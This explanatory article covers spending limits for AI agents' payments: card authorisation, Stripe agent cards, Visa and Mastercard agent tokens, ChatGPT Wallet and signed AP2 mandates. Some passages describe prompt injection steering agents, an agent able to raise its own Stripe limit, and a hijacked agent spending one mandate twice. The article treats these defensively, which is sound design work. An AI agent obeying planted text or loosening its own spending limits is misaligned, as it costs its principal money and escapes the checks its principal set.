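# Spending limits and budget controls in payment systems for AI agents

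## What is a spending limit for an AI agent, and why did payment companies build them?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, and since 2024 those actions have come to include paying for things. The person or organisation whose money the agent uses is called its principal. A spending limit is a rule that makes a payment system refuse payments above a set amount or outside set conditions. For example, it might cap each payment at $100 or allow payments only to airlines and hotels. Card networks, payment processors, AI companies and sellers of cryptocurrency wallets now offer such rules for agents, though most of the rules existed before the agents did.

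### One purchase, from cardholder to cinema

In January 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced the first authenticated purchase by an AI agent on its network in Australia. The agent, which ran on the Australian company Maincode's language model Matilda, bought cinema tickets from Event Cinemas with a debit card issued by Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A company called IPSI processed the payment. The principal was the cardholder, who had consented to the purchase.

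Suppose the tickets cost A$40. The agent submits the card details at the cinema's checkout, and the processor, acting for the cinema's bank (the "acquirer"), sends a request through the network to the issuing bank. The answer, approve or decline, comes back along the same route. This stage is called authorisation. *How CAS Works*, a U.S. Treasury guide to how the American government takes card payments, separates it from the later stage of clearing and settlement. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), based on a briefing that Mastercard officials gave to Federal Reserve analysts, lists the checks behind the answer. The card must be valid, the account must be open and in good standing, and there must be enough buying power for the amount. Fraud checks run at several points on the way. Mastercard reported that its network took an average of 130 milliseconds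 to respond in 2012.

If the payment is approved, the agent gets its tickets and the cinema gets something like a promise of payment, but no money has moved yet. The FDIC, the American deposit insurer and bank supervisor, says that at this stage "only financial liability has shifted". The money moves at settlement. Merchants typically submit their approved sales in batches, at least once a day, and the network calculates what each issuing bank owes and what each acquirer is due. The issuing bank then pays, the acquirer credits the cinema, and A$40 comes off the cardholder's account.

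A spending limit has to take effect at or before authorisation, because under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy described, an issuing bank must honour an authorised sale if the merchant and its acquirer submit it on time. After authorisation, the principal can dispute the charge, but a dispute is slower and may fail.

Even a limit that works perfectly at authorisation does not fully determine what the principal pays. Stripe, a payment processor that also lets businesses issue cards, explains in *Issuing for agents* that the settled amount can differ from the authorised one because a restaurant adds a tip or a supplier charges the wrong sum. In its example, a $75 authorisation settles at $92, and the remedy is to dispute the extra $17. Some merchants also charge a card without requesting authorisation, which is called a force post. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*,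 network rules require the issuer to process these charges even on a single-use card that Stripe has already cancelled.

### The kinds of limit

Most limits attach to a delegated credential, which is a card number, token or signed key that lets the agent pay without holding the principal's own account details. The table below sets out the main kinds. Several of its examples are Stripe's, including one from *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, a guide to Stripe's first toolkit for agents. Spendesk provides cards for companies' employees. Circle offers agents a wallet for stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Circle's own stablecoin is USDC. ampersend sells software for managing agents' wallets. The other two examples, PayBox and ChatGPT Wallet, are consumer products. Fortune (2026) covered PayBox, a wallet for AI assistants,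 in July, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT Wallet in November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction ceiling | The size of one payment | PayBox users can hold an agent to purchases under $100 |
| Period limit | The total in a day, week or month, after which the allowance renews | Circle's default of 100 USDC a month |
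| Total budget | The total the agent may ever spend on a task or credential | Stripe's sample card for one flight, with an all-time limit of $300 |
| Limit on the number of payments | How often the credential works | A virtual card that Stripe cancels after one payment |
| Merchant restriction | Where the agent can pay | Stripe's sample card for a travel agent, good only for airlines and hotels |
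| Expiry | How long the credential lasts | Spendesk's single-use card, which lapses 15 days after the employee opens its details |
| Revocation | Any payment after the principal withdraws the credential | A command to Stripe that makes a card inactive |
| Required human approval | Payments that no person has confirmed | ChatGPT Wallet's security check on every purchase |
| Balance cap | The amount the agent may hold at one time | Nearest case: ampersend's automatic sweep of surplus funds out of an agent's wallet |

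Designers usually combine several of these limits because each leaves a gap. A $100 limit per transaction, for example, doesn't stop an agent from making dozens of $99 purchases. One of Stripe's code samples therefore puts two limits on the same card, $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month, so ten mistaken $100 purchases would use up the month's allowance. Because the allowance renews each month, a faulty agent could still lose $12,000 in a year unless a total budget, an expiry date or a person stops it. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, date-based periods start at midnight UTC, so an agent could in principle spend one month's allowance just before midnight on the last day of the month and the next month's just after.

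The balance cap is the only limit in the table that restricts how much money an agent may hold rather than how much it may spend. An agent that may spend only $50 a day can still build up a large balance if it also sells things. With a $50 balance cap, an agent can still spend thousands in a day if someone keeps refilling its wallet.

Balance caps are also rare. The ampersend sweep moves idle money to another account. The principal sets the balance that triggers the sweep and the reserve that stays behind. A true cap would reject the money instead of moving it after it arrives. Prepaid wallets limit the owner's loss, but they don't by themselves limit what the agent might earn. *Agentic wallet contracts*, part of the TON blockchain's developer documentation, tells owners that an agent can spend only what they have deposited, and that they should deposit only what they can afford to lose.

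### Why agents prompted new limits

Card issuers have long managed human overspending with credit limits and fraud detection. The new worries about AI agents were clear in June 2026, when Visa announced that it would connect its network to ChatGPT. WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* reported that a customer's agent might overspend or buy the wrong item, or the customer might deny having authorised the purchase, and that banks feared the resulting fraud claims.

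Payment companies built spending limits partly because agents can spend money quickly. TON warns that a misbehaving agent can empty its wallet before the owner reacts. An agent that mistakes a confirmation page for an error page may also keep placing the same order, and each order will look normal to the bank because it uses a genuine card at a familiar merchant for an ordinary amount. Stripe suggests that developers check for an unusual number of attempts in a short time, which would catch repeated orders that a limit on each payment would miss.

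Agents also decide what to do partly from what they read, much of which strangers wrote. An attacker can plant text in a web page or product listing to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged that giving ChatGPT its own virtual computer and the ability to carry out tasks created a new surface for hackers to attack, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*. Agents may also act when nobody is watching. OpenAI's "dots", the agents through which people use ChatGPT Wallet, are always on, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

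Telling an agent to stay under $500 doesn't reliably limit its spending, because a prompt is only an input to the model, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Stripe's toolkit guide calls agents "non-deterministic" for this reason and puts the controls in ordinary software around the model. Steve Kaliski, the Stripe engineer who wrote the guide, made the same distinction in a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). He said that looser behaviour helps an agent find products, but that credentials, payments and checkout have to work the same way every time. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* takes this separation furthest. It describes an agent that Fireblocks, a provider of digital asset infrastructure, built for x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a single web request. The agent's code contains no spending limit. The agent has to ask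 Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the limits at that point.

Spending limits seem to belong outside the model, because planted text may fool the model but can't affect a rule that the model does not run. This protection works only if the agent can't change the rule. An agent with full access to its principal's Stripe account could raise its own limit, so there is good reason to follow Stripe's advice and give agents restricted keys.

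Payment companies also had a commercial reason to build spending limits, which was to remove the checkout click. The Paypers reported that in a purchase Visa and Banco do Brasil carried out in Brazil, the consumer set the limits and scope beforehand and did not have to approve each action. ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, requires approval for every purchase. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. Only after this approval does the network issue a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. This is safer, but the user has to be present each time. A limit set in advance restricts the agent while letting it buy without the user present.

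### What company cards contributed

Employers had already dealt with a similar problem by issuing cards with spending rules, which let staff buy things without access to the company's bank account. Virtual cards, which are card numbers without the plastic, allowed tighter control because an issuer can create one for a single purchase and cancel it afterwards. Fireblocks says it copies the oversight companies have over human purchasing: a limit per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors, and sign-off for large sums. Kaliski led Stripe's card-issuing business for four years before he turned to agents. In October 2026, Ryan Taylor of WEX, which sells virtual cards to businesses, argued in PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* that such controls could solve one of the hardest problems with agents. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the products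 support his account of where the controls came from.

Stripe's guide gives a simple example of the transfer. A user asks for a flight from New York to San Francisco for under $500. The agent finds one for $250 and another for $300, and the user picks the $300 flight. The developer's software then creates a virtual card with an all-time limit of $300. The agent pays with the card, and the software can deactivate it once the purchase goes through. Because the limit matches the price of the chosen flight, the card can't be used to spend the other $200 of the user's budget.

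Stripe also lets the principal's own software approve or decline each payment an agent tries to make. Stripe sends the software the amount, the merchant's name and any labels the developer attached to the card, such as an order number or the one supplier allowed for that order. The software has two seconds by default to respond before Stripe falls back on the card's standing rules. This check can stop a $99 payment to the wrong supplier, which a fixed $100 limit would allow.

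Spending limits for AI agents also share some old problems with ordinary payment cards. Merchants often run a small test charge to check that a card is real. Spendesk warns employees that the test and the purchase together can exceed the card's balance, so a payment can fail even when the budget matches the price. It advises them to request slightly more than the purchase costs. Stripe keeps uncollected test charges of $1 or less from using up a single-use card. Developers who set an agent's budget to the exact price can expect test charges to cause some refusals.

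### From developer toolkits to consumer wallets

- August 2024: Skyfire, a start-up from two former Ripple executives, launches with $8.5 million, as SiliconANGLE's *AI payment processing startup Skyfire launches with $8.5M in funding* (2024) reported; its prepaid stablecoin wallets have limits per payment and per period, and a person reviews attempts to overspend, according to PaySpace Magazine.
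- November 2024: Stripe releases its agent toolkit, with a warning, which The Letter Two's *Stripe Releases SDK Enabling Payment and Billing Capabilities for AI Agents* (2024) relayed, that it is "an early exploration".
- 2025: Visa launches Intelligent Commerce, with limits that consumers set themselves; a Visa executive's example was a $500 ceiling for a hotel or an airline ticket, as VentureBeat reported.
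- December 2025: Visa counts hundreds of controlled purchases by agents in live conditions.
- January 2026: Mastercard announces the Australian cinema tickets.
- Early 2026: Mastercard's first agent purchases follow in New Zealand, with the bank Westpac, and in Europe, with Santander, according to Electronic Payments International.
- April 2026: Stripe opens its consumer wallet, Link, to agents, with a one-time card for each task and the user's approval for each payment.
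- June 2026: Visa and OpenAI announce their partnership, reported in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).
- July 2026: The payments company MoonPay launches PayBox for users of Claude and ChatGPT.
- August 2026: Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduces stablecoin wallets with optional spending limits and a list of permitted merchants, as Fortune (2026) reported.
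- November 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

In June, Axios described an OpenAI system in which users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements so that agents could eventually pay without a manual checkout each time. But the wallet OpenAI released in November requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI told Reuters only that it expects users to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods.

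## How do card networks and card issuers limit what an agent can spend?

More than one of the companies that handle a card payment can refuse it. Visa and Mastercard apply limits in the network, between the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank. Stripe applies limits as a card issuer, and it also offers a token that restricts a payment at the seller's end. A network receives the cardholder's request only if the agent's software registers it. An issuer sees every charge to a card but may not know what task the charge was for.

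### A token that works for one agent

Visa's system for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, replaces the card number with a token, a stand-in number that shops can accept through an ordinary checkout form. Visa keeps the link between the token and the real card. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already use such tokens, but according to Visa's overview for developers, an agent's token works only when that specific agent is buying for a specific user.

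To enforce this, Visa has to know which agent is making a request. A developer therefore needs a token requestor ID, which identifies whoever requests tokens from Visa. Under Visa's onboarding instructions, a company with one branded agent can hold its own ID. Other developers can go through an intermediary that holds the ID and labels each request with the client behind it. Developers also register their agents with Visa, which checks an agent's digital signature when the agent requests payment credentials. The ID identifies the agent as a product, so it doesn't by itself distinguish two copies of the agent running at once for the same person.

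The cardholder then enrols a card. In Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the agent's software sends an enrolment request, and Visa creates a token that stays pending until the cardholder proves their identity. They usually do this with a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on their phone or computer and is unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Each passkey covers one combination of device and card. If the device is new, the issuing bank can ask for further proof, such as a one-time code sent by text message or a confirmation in the bank's app.

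### Two comparisons before the bank decides

The spending limit on an active token comes from a separate instruction, which the agent's software registers with Visa when the cardholder asks for something. The instruction must contain a maximum amount (Visa's term is "decline threshold"), a description, an end time and evidence that the cardholder verified their identity. A preferred merchant and a quantity are optional.

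One of the guide's sample requests is for black running shoes in size 10.5, with a limit of $150. Suppose the agent finds a pair for $130. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent's software registers the $150 instruction with an end time of Friday evening, and Visa returns an ID for it.
2. The cardholder picks the $130 pair and the card to pay with.
3. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials under that ID. It has to give the shop's name, country and web address, and the total of $130.
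4. Visa compares this request with the instruction. The price is under $150 and Friday evening hasn't passed, so Visa releases the credentials.
5. The agent enters them at the shop's checkout.
6. The shop's bank sends an authorisation request, and Visa compares it with what the agent asked for in step 3.
7. If they match, Visa forwards the request to the issuing bank, which runs its usual checks and can still decline.

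If the agent chose a $170 pair instead, its request for credentials would exceed the instruction and fail at step 4. If the agent asked for $130 but the shop tried to charge $170, the payment would fail at step 6. Mark Nelsen, Visa's head of consumer products, said in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* that Visa loads the instruction into VisaNet, its processing network, and "if everything matches, we'll send the transaction to the issuing bank". He also said a user can require the agent to ask before it spends above a certain amount or buys from an unfamiliar seller.

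Merchants are harder to compare than amounts. An agent might report a shop by the name on its website, Northside Running, while the authorisation request contains the name its bank uses, NSR Retail Group. Visa's overview says that "a mechanism must be available" to link the two identifiers. Without one, Visa would have to refuse some legitimate purchases or let some mismatches through.

Amounts can also differ for innocent reasons. If the shop adds $8 for delivery after the agent has asked for credentials, the authorisation request will be for $138 rather than $130. Visa's guide has fields for tax, shipping and handling, so a developer can include them in the total from the start. The guide doesn't state how large a difference Visa would tolerate.

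### Several purchases under one instruction

Another of Visa's sample requests is for a list of school supplies with a total under $100. If the agent spends $45 at each of three shops, each purchase is under $100, but the total is $135. To refuse the third purchase, whoever enforces the limit needs a record of the first two.

Visa's developer guide doesn't specify whether the decline threshold limits each purchase separately or the total spent under an instruction. One of the guide's code samples sets a threshold of $10,000 and marks the purchase as weekly. Over ten weeks, a per-purchase limit would let the agent spend up to $100,000, while a total budget would stop it at $10,000.

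A developer who needs a total budget should therefore keep a separate count. After the first $45 purchase, the software could lower the instruction's limit to $55, and after the second to $10, so that Visa would refuse the third. Visa allows such updates, but they can also raise a limit. The guide requires evidence of the cardholder's verification for an update, yet it makes the passkey's identifier mandatory for cancelling an instruction and optional for changing one. That seems the wrong way round, since only a change can cost the cardholder money, by raising the limit.

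The missing total matters much more when people set a limit and leave the agent to shop alone, as the consumer did in Visa's test with Banco do Brasil, than when the cardholder is present. In the process the guide describes, the agent can fetch credentials only after the customer has chosen a product, so the customer would have a chance to notice the third shop.

### How Mastercard Agent Pay compares

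Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025, the same month as Visa's system. Like Visa's, it gives agents tokenised credentials instead of card numbers. Mastercard planned to build on the tokens that merchants already use, through payment companies such as Braintree and Checkout.com.

Mastercard puts more emphasis on what the retailer learns. In its framework for agent purchases, a payment comes with "purchase intent data", which includes the basket's contents, the transaction limit and how long the permission is valid. With this data, the retailer can notice that an agent is about to buy ten pairs of shoes when the customer wanted one. It can also recognise a verified agent and keep the data as an audit trail in case the customer later disputes the charge.

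Sharing the limit may lead to higher prices, though. A shop that learns a customer will pay up to $150 has a reason to quote $149. Sharing it does no harm once the price is fixed, so developers would do well to withhold the limit until then.

Mastercard also wants a more reliable record of what the customer approved. It says it is working with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, on a digital credential that would confirm the amount, merchant and product details. In Visa's guide, the request for credentials already has optional fields for product names, quantities and unit prices.

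Developers can set spending limits for an agent without connecting to the card networks themselves. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses, describes a ready-made process. The developer enrols a card through a network provider and sets spending rules for a specific purchase. Once the consumer approves the purchase, the agent receives a credential that works once and then expires. The agent can't use one credential to pay several shops, but if the consumer has set an overall budget, the developer still has to add up the purchases.

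### One Stripe card and three purchases

With Stripe's Issuing for agents, a business creates a virtual card for its agent and attaches the limits to the card itself. Nobody has to register an instruction for each purchase. Suppose a business gives a travel agent one card that combines the limits in Stripe's code samples: airlines and hotels only, $100 per payment and $1,000 per month. The agent has already spent $880 this month. It then tries to make three purchases, in this order:

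| Purchase | Merchant category | $100 limit per payment | Month's total if approved | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel room, $95 | Allowed | Within the limit | $975 | Approved |
| Restaurant meal, $20 | Not allowed | Within the limit | $995 | Refused |
| Airline seat, $60 | Allowed | Within the limit | $1,035 | Refused |

The payment for the meal fails only because of where the agent tried to spend the money. The hotel room used up most of what the agent had left to spend that month, so there isn't enough for the airline seat.

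Stripe calls this kind of limit "rolling", but it resets with the calendar, so the agent could buy the same $60 seat on the first of the next month.

Stripe keeps a running total of a card's spending, and the business can track it too. In another of Stripe's samples, a card has a monthly limit of $500, and the business's software adds up the approved charges. When the total reaches 80% of the limit, or $400, the software can alert the cardholder or lower the limit. The sample lowers it to $400, which would effectively block further spending until the next month.

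A business can also set a limit for a cardholder rather than a card, which covers all of the cardholder's cards together. An agent with three cards, each limited to $1,000 a month, could spend $3,000 a month. A monthly limit of $1,000 on the cardholder would cap the total at $1,000.

Corporate agent cards, such as those from Mercury, which provides business accounts, work like employee cards but are used by software. Stripe suggests using them for purposes such as buying inventory for resale and paying operating expenses. Stripe also lets financial technology companies and marketplaces issue cards to their own customers. The customers choose the limits and permitted merchant categories, and the platform can see every transaction. For example, an accounting platform could give each client's purchasing agent a card and let the client decide how much the agent may spend.

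### Tokens for a single seller

An agent can use a Stripe card by entering the card's number on a checkout page. It can also pay with a token that Visa or Mastercard creates from the card, or with a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe creates. Only one seller can charge a Shared Payment Token, up to a set amount and before a set time. For example, an agent could give a bookshop a token that lets it charge up to $60 within the next hour.

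Here the seller's payment processor handles the token, so the check can happen before the card network receives a request. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a similar arrangement for purchases in ChatGPT. The buyer saves a payment method there, and the payment details go directly to the seller's processor or secure card storage. The processor then handles the payment like any other order. Each delegated payment can be used only once. Stripe's token was the first to work with the specification.

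The card's own limits still apply when an agent pays with a token. If the travel agent above had $25 left on its card for the month and created a $60 token for an airline, Stripe should still refuse a $60 charge. Probably the most useful way to combine these products is to set the overall budget on the card and create a token for each purchase, which caps total spending and lets each seller charge only what its purchase requires.

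### ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, requires the user to approve each purchase rather than relying on a preset budget. The card network issues a token only after the user approves the items and the total, so neither the agent nor the shop has anything to charge before then. Each approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

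OpenAI says its wallet is the first to hide card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase while keeping the rewards and protections of users' existing cards. Stripe's Link had already offered agents one-time cards in April, with the user approving each payment. OpenAI's claim to be first therefore seems to rest on the security check and on the rewards and protections users keep.

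The wallet's first users are adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who also need an eligible American card. OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now, Constantin reported. According to Fortune (2026), Instant Checkout, an earlier way to buy in ChatGPT, charged merchants 4%, and they considered that too expensive.

Pogorelec pointed out that ChatGPT Wallet's tokens work with existing checkouts, but a shop's fraud software may still reject an approved purchase. Shops that have spent years blocking automated buyers now have to let some of them in. OpenAI has asked websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots, and is working with fraud-detection companies such as Forter and Riskified. Some businesses refuse agents on purpose. Constantin reported that United Airlines plans to block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them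 from buying on its platform. Such refusals may restrict what a ChatGPT Wallet user's agent can buy more than any spending limit does.

Users now approve a specific basket at a known price, but OpenAI expects them to later delegate purchases within limits they set in advance. With a monthly budget, a user would approve purchases that nobody has chosen yet, and some company would have to track the total. The card network or OpenAI could do this. The network seems the better choice because it sees the charges even if OpenAI's software fails to record them correctly.

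### What people can use now

ChatGPT Wallet is available to a group OpenAI chose. Businesses can apply for Stripe's agent cards, but platforms that want to issue cards to their customers have to contact Stripe first.

The status of Visa Intelligent Commerce is less clear. In April 2025, PYMNTS reported that its programming interfaces were live for partners that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung and Stripe. But Visa labelled the September 2025 version of its developer guide a pilot release and warned that the passkey service might contain bugs or unfinished work. Its overview for developers also described the product as still in development and deployment. To process real payments, a developer must now test with sample data, pass a certification stage and then enter production, with Visa's approval at each step. Connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days.

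Mastercard has carried out real purchases with banks in several countries. In an announcement on FinTech Gate, the company said it planned to enable all its American cardholders for Agent Pay by the 2025 holiday season, starting with Citi and U.S. Bank customers. An enabled card is of little use until its owner has an agent that can pay with it. Mastercard's credential with the FIDO Alliance is still in development, and the spending caps that Visa and OpenAI described in June for ChatGPT users are still only planned.

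### Cancelled cards, late charges and refunds

The products differ in who adds up the spending and in how a principal can stop it:

| Product | Who keeps the running total | How the principal stops further spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The issuing bank, for the whole card; Visa specifies no total per instruction | The agent's software cancels the instruction |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The issuing bank, for the whole card | The permission runs out, or the bank blocks the card |
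| Stripe Issuing for agents | Stripe, for each card or cardholder | The business makes the card inactive |
| Shared Payment Token | Stripe, on a Stripe card behind the token; the token itself covers one payment | The token expires |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The issuing bank, for the whole card | The user declines to approve the next purchase |

None of these companies promises that revocation will take effect within a set number of seconds. Stripe comes closest by telling businesses to freeze a suspicious card immediately, which takes a single command. Visa's guide doesn't say how soon a cancellation takes effect. Its cancellation request also comes from the agent's own software, which is awkward if the principal wants to cancel because the agent is misbehaving. In that case the principal should probably ask the issuing bank to block the card. Developers who use Basis Theory's service can also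 let consumers remove their enrolled cards.

Revocation does little about payments that the issuer has already authorised. Suppose the travel agent books its $95 hotel room on Monday, and the business freezes the card on Tuesday. On Wednesday the hotel submits a charge of $110 because the guest took something from the minibar. The freeze blocks new bookings, but the hotel can still collect for the old one. The $100 limit doesn't help either, because Stripe applied it to the $95 authorisation. The business can dispute the extra $15, but the dispute expires unless the business submits it through Stripe within 110 days of the charge clearing.

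The same problem exists for the other products, since they all use ordinary card payments. Visa adds a complication because its instructions and payment credentials can have different lifetimes. In one of the guide's samples, the security data for a payment lasts seven days (10,080 minutes). An agent could fetch credentials on Thursday under an instruction that ends on Friday, and the shop might not request authorisation until it ships the goods on Sunday. The guide doesn't specify whether Visa would refuse that charge, or what happens if the cardholder cancels the instruction before the shop requests authorisation. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the credentials a lifetime no longer than the instruction's.

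Refunds usually start with the shop. With ChatGPT Wallet, businesses still handle returns, and the cardholder can use the card's dispute process if that fails. Axios reports that under the plan Visa and OpenAI announced in June, Visa would handle refunds and chargebacks, which are payment reversals made through the banks.

A monthly allowance also needs a rule for refunds, such as whether the agent can spend another $95 if the hotel refunds the $95 room. Visa's guide doesn't cover this, and Stripe's guide to agent cards mentions refunds only as transactions that a business can track. If refunds never restore the allowance, an agent that returns a faulty item may be unable to buy a replacement. If they restore it as soon as a shop promises the money, the agent can spend the same $95 twice before any of it comes back. A sensible rule would be to restore the allowance only when the refund reaches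 the card.

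## How does a signed mandate carry a budget, and what happens when agents delegate to other agents?

Card limits work because every payment passes through a bank, a network or a card issuer. An agent that pays many sellers in several ways may have no single company watching all of its spending. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore has the user sign a record, called a mandate, of what the agent may do. The agent shows the mandate to each company involved in a purchase, and the digital signature lets those companies confirm who approved it and that nobody has changed it since.

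Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance with version 0.2. Two working groups there will continue to standardise it.

### Two concert tickets for $1,000

In one of AP2's examples, a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user won't be there then, so the agent has to pay on its own.

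The agent first tells the user its interpretation of what they want to buy. It then drafts two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software rather than a language model. The user reads the mandates there and approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the trusted surface signs them. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, while the payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money.

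Both mandates are "open" at this point, which means they state conditions but don't yet refer to a particular order. The checkout mandate might name the ticket seller, a quantity of two and the ticket types the user would accept. The payment mandate might name the same seller and a maximum of $1,000. Each also contains the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can use the mandate, so a thief who copies just the mandate can't spend anything.

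Suppose the tickets go on sale at $460 each. The seller creates an order for $920 and signs it. The agent's software computes a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anything in the order changed. It puts the hash into a "closed" version of each mandate and signs both closed mandates with the agent's key. They authorise only this order.

Three companies now check the purchase:

- The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the signatures and the payment conditions. The price is under $1,000 and the seller is on the list, so the provider releases a payment token, much like the card tokens that Visa and Mastercard issue. A card network may run the same checks.
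- The seller checks that the hash matches its current order and that the user would accept both tickets.
- The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and then takes the payment.

AP2 requires companies to run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use a language model to talk to the agent. The seller then signs a receipt for the checkout, and the processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user allowed, which order the agent accepted and whether the payment succeeded.

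If the tickets cost $530 each, the credential provider would refuse the $1,060 payment. If the seller added a $50 fee after the agent signed, the hash would no longer match the order.

"Close to the main stage" is harder to enforce than the price. Version 0.2 matches items by their identifiers, so someone has to turn the user's wish into a list of ticket types before the user signs. A concert that isn't on sale yet may not have any ticket types to list. A seller that can't tell whether it has what the user wants may ask the user to come back and confirm, and the good seats may be gone by then.

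The separate mandates also make it easier to hide the $1,000 limit from the seller, who might otherwise raise the price. Version 0.2 defines two conditions for checkout mandates, the permitted merchants and the items, and neither reveals how much the user would pay. A seller could still learn the limit, though, because the payment token it forwards may contain the payment mandate, and some sellers process their own payments.

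### Which conditions need a running total

An open payment mandate can hold eight kinds of condition. A company can check most of them from the payment in front of it, but two depend on what the agent has done before:

| Condition | What it restricts | Needs a record of earlier payments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount range | The smallest and largest single payment | No |
| Allowed payees | Which sellers the agent may pay | No |
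| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts it may use | No |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Which companies may start a bank payment for the user | No |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates | No |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to | No |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, with an optional maximum count | Yes |
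| Budget | The total across all payments under the mandate | Yes |

The concert tickets need only an amount range, because the agent buys once. A budget is for a mandate that the agent can reuse. Suppose a user signs a mandate for office supplies with a budget of $1,000, the figure in AP2's sample. The agent spends $380, then $410, and later tries to spend $250. Under AP2's rule, the new payment plus all earlier ones must not exceed the budget. The total would be $1,040, so the payment should be refused. But a company that knows only about the $250 payment would compare it with $1,000 and approve it.

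The signature proves that the user set the limit at $1,000, but the signed text doesn't change as the agent spends. After the agent has spent $790, the mandate still shows a $1,000 limit, and only a party that has recorded the payments can tell that $210 remains. Anyone who checks the mandate can therefore enforce a transaction ceiling, but enforcing a total budget also requires a record of earlier payments.

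AP2 requires a running total but doesn't specify which company should keep it. The seller is a poor choice because it sees only its own sales. The agent's software can track every purchase, and under AP2 it should narrow what an open mandate allows after each successful one, but the budget is meant to restrain the agent. The credential provider seems the best choice because it sees every payment made with the cards or accounts it supplies and already has to store the payment receipts.

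One mandate can allow several payment methods. AP2's sample lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If different providers supply the two and each tracks only its own payments, an agent with a $1,000 budget could spend $1,000 through each. A user who wants a firm $1,000 limit should probably allow payment methods from only one provider.

Companies also have to interpret the numbers the same way. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in a sample mandate. The budget condition doesn't specify a unit, and $1,000 appears as 1000.00 in its sample. If a wallet wrote a $1,000 budget in cents and the credential provider read the number as dollars, the agent would have a budget of $100,000. The maximum count is also ambiguous. A payment passes if the "current occurrences" don't exceed the maximum, so a company that counts only earlier payments could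 allow a thirteenth monthly payment under a limit of 12.

### One mandate, used twice

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they tell developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. Yet the protocol relies mainly on the agent to follow the rule against using an open mandate twice. The agent must not present the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. Credential providers, networks and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping purchases.

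Suppose the user in the ticket example had allowed two sellers, and planted text had taken over the agent. The agent could place a $920 order with each seller in the same minute. Each order would satisfy the mandate, and the user would pay $1,840 for four tickets.

AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. That code could refuse the second order while the first was pending, regardless of the language model's output. This protects the user as long as the model can't reach the key or forge a receipt, but the user still depends on whoever wrote the agent's software. AP2 would be safer if it also required credential providers to reject overlapping purchases. These providers don't share the agent's software, and they can see both requests if both orders use the same wallet.

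### A ceiling on each token, or one shared ledger

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which gives an agent a signed token that lists the tools it may use, an expiry time and a budget. The budget is a ceiling, and Prakash deliberately leaves the running total out of the token. When an agent uses a token with a 50-cent budget, the verifier checks that the budget is not negative but doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. The agent could therefore make ten 50-cent purchases and spend $5. It can report the actual cost in a signed record at the end, but Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the software that runs the agents.

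This design is fast because a verifier needs only the token and the right public keys, so it doesn't have to contact a central service for each request. In Prakash's tests, checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds with the Rust version. In a live test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for less than 0.1% of the total time. A ceiling per token also works well as a spending limit if each token is used for only one payment, but if tokens are reusable, someone has to keep a ledger of earlier payments.

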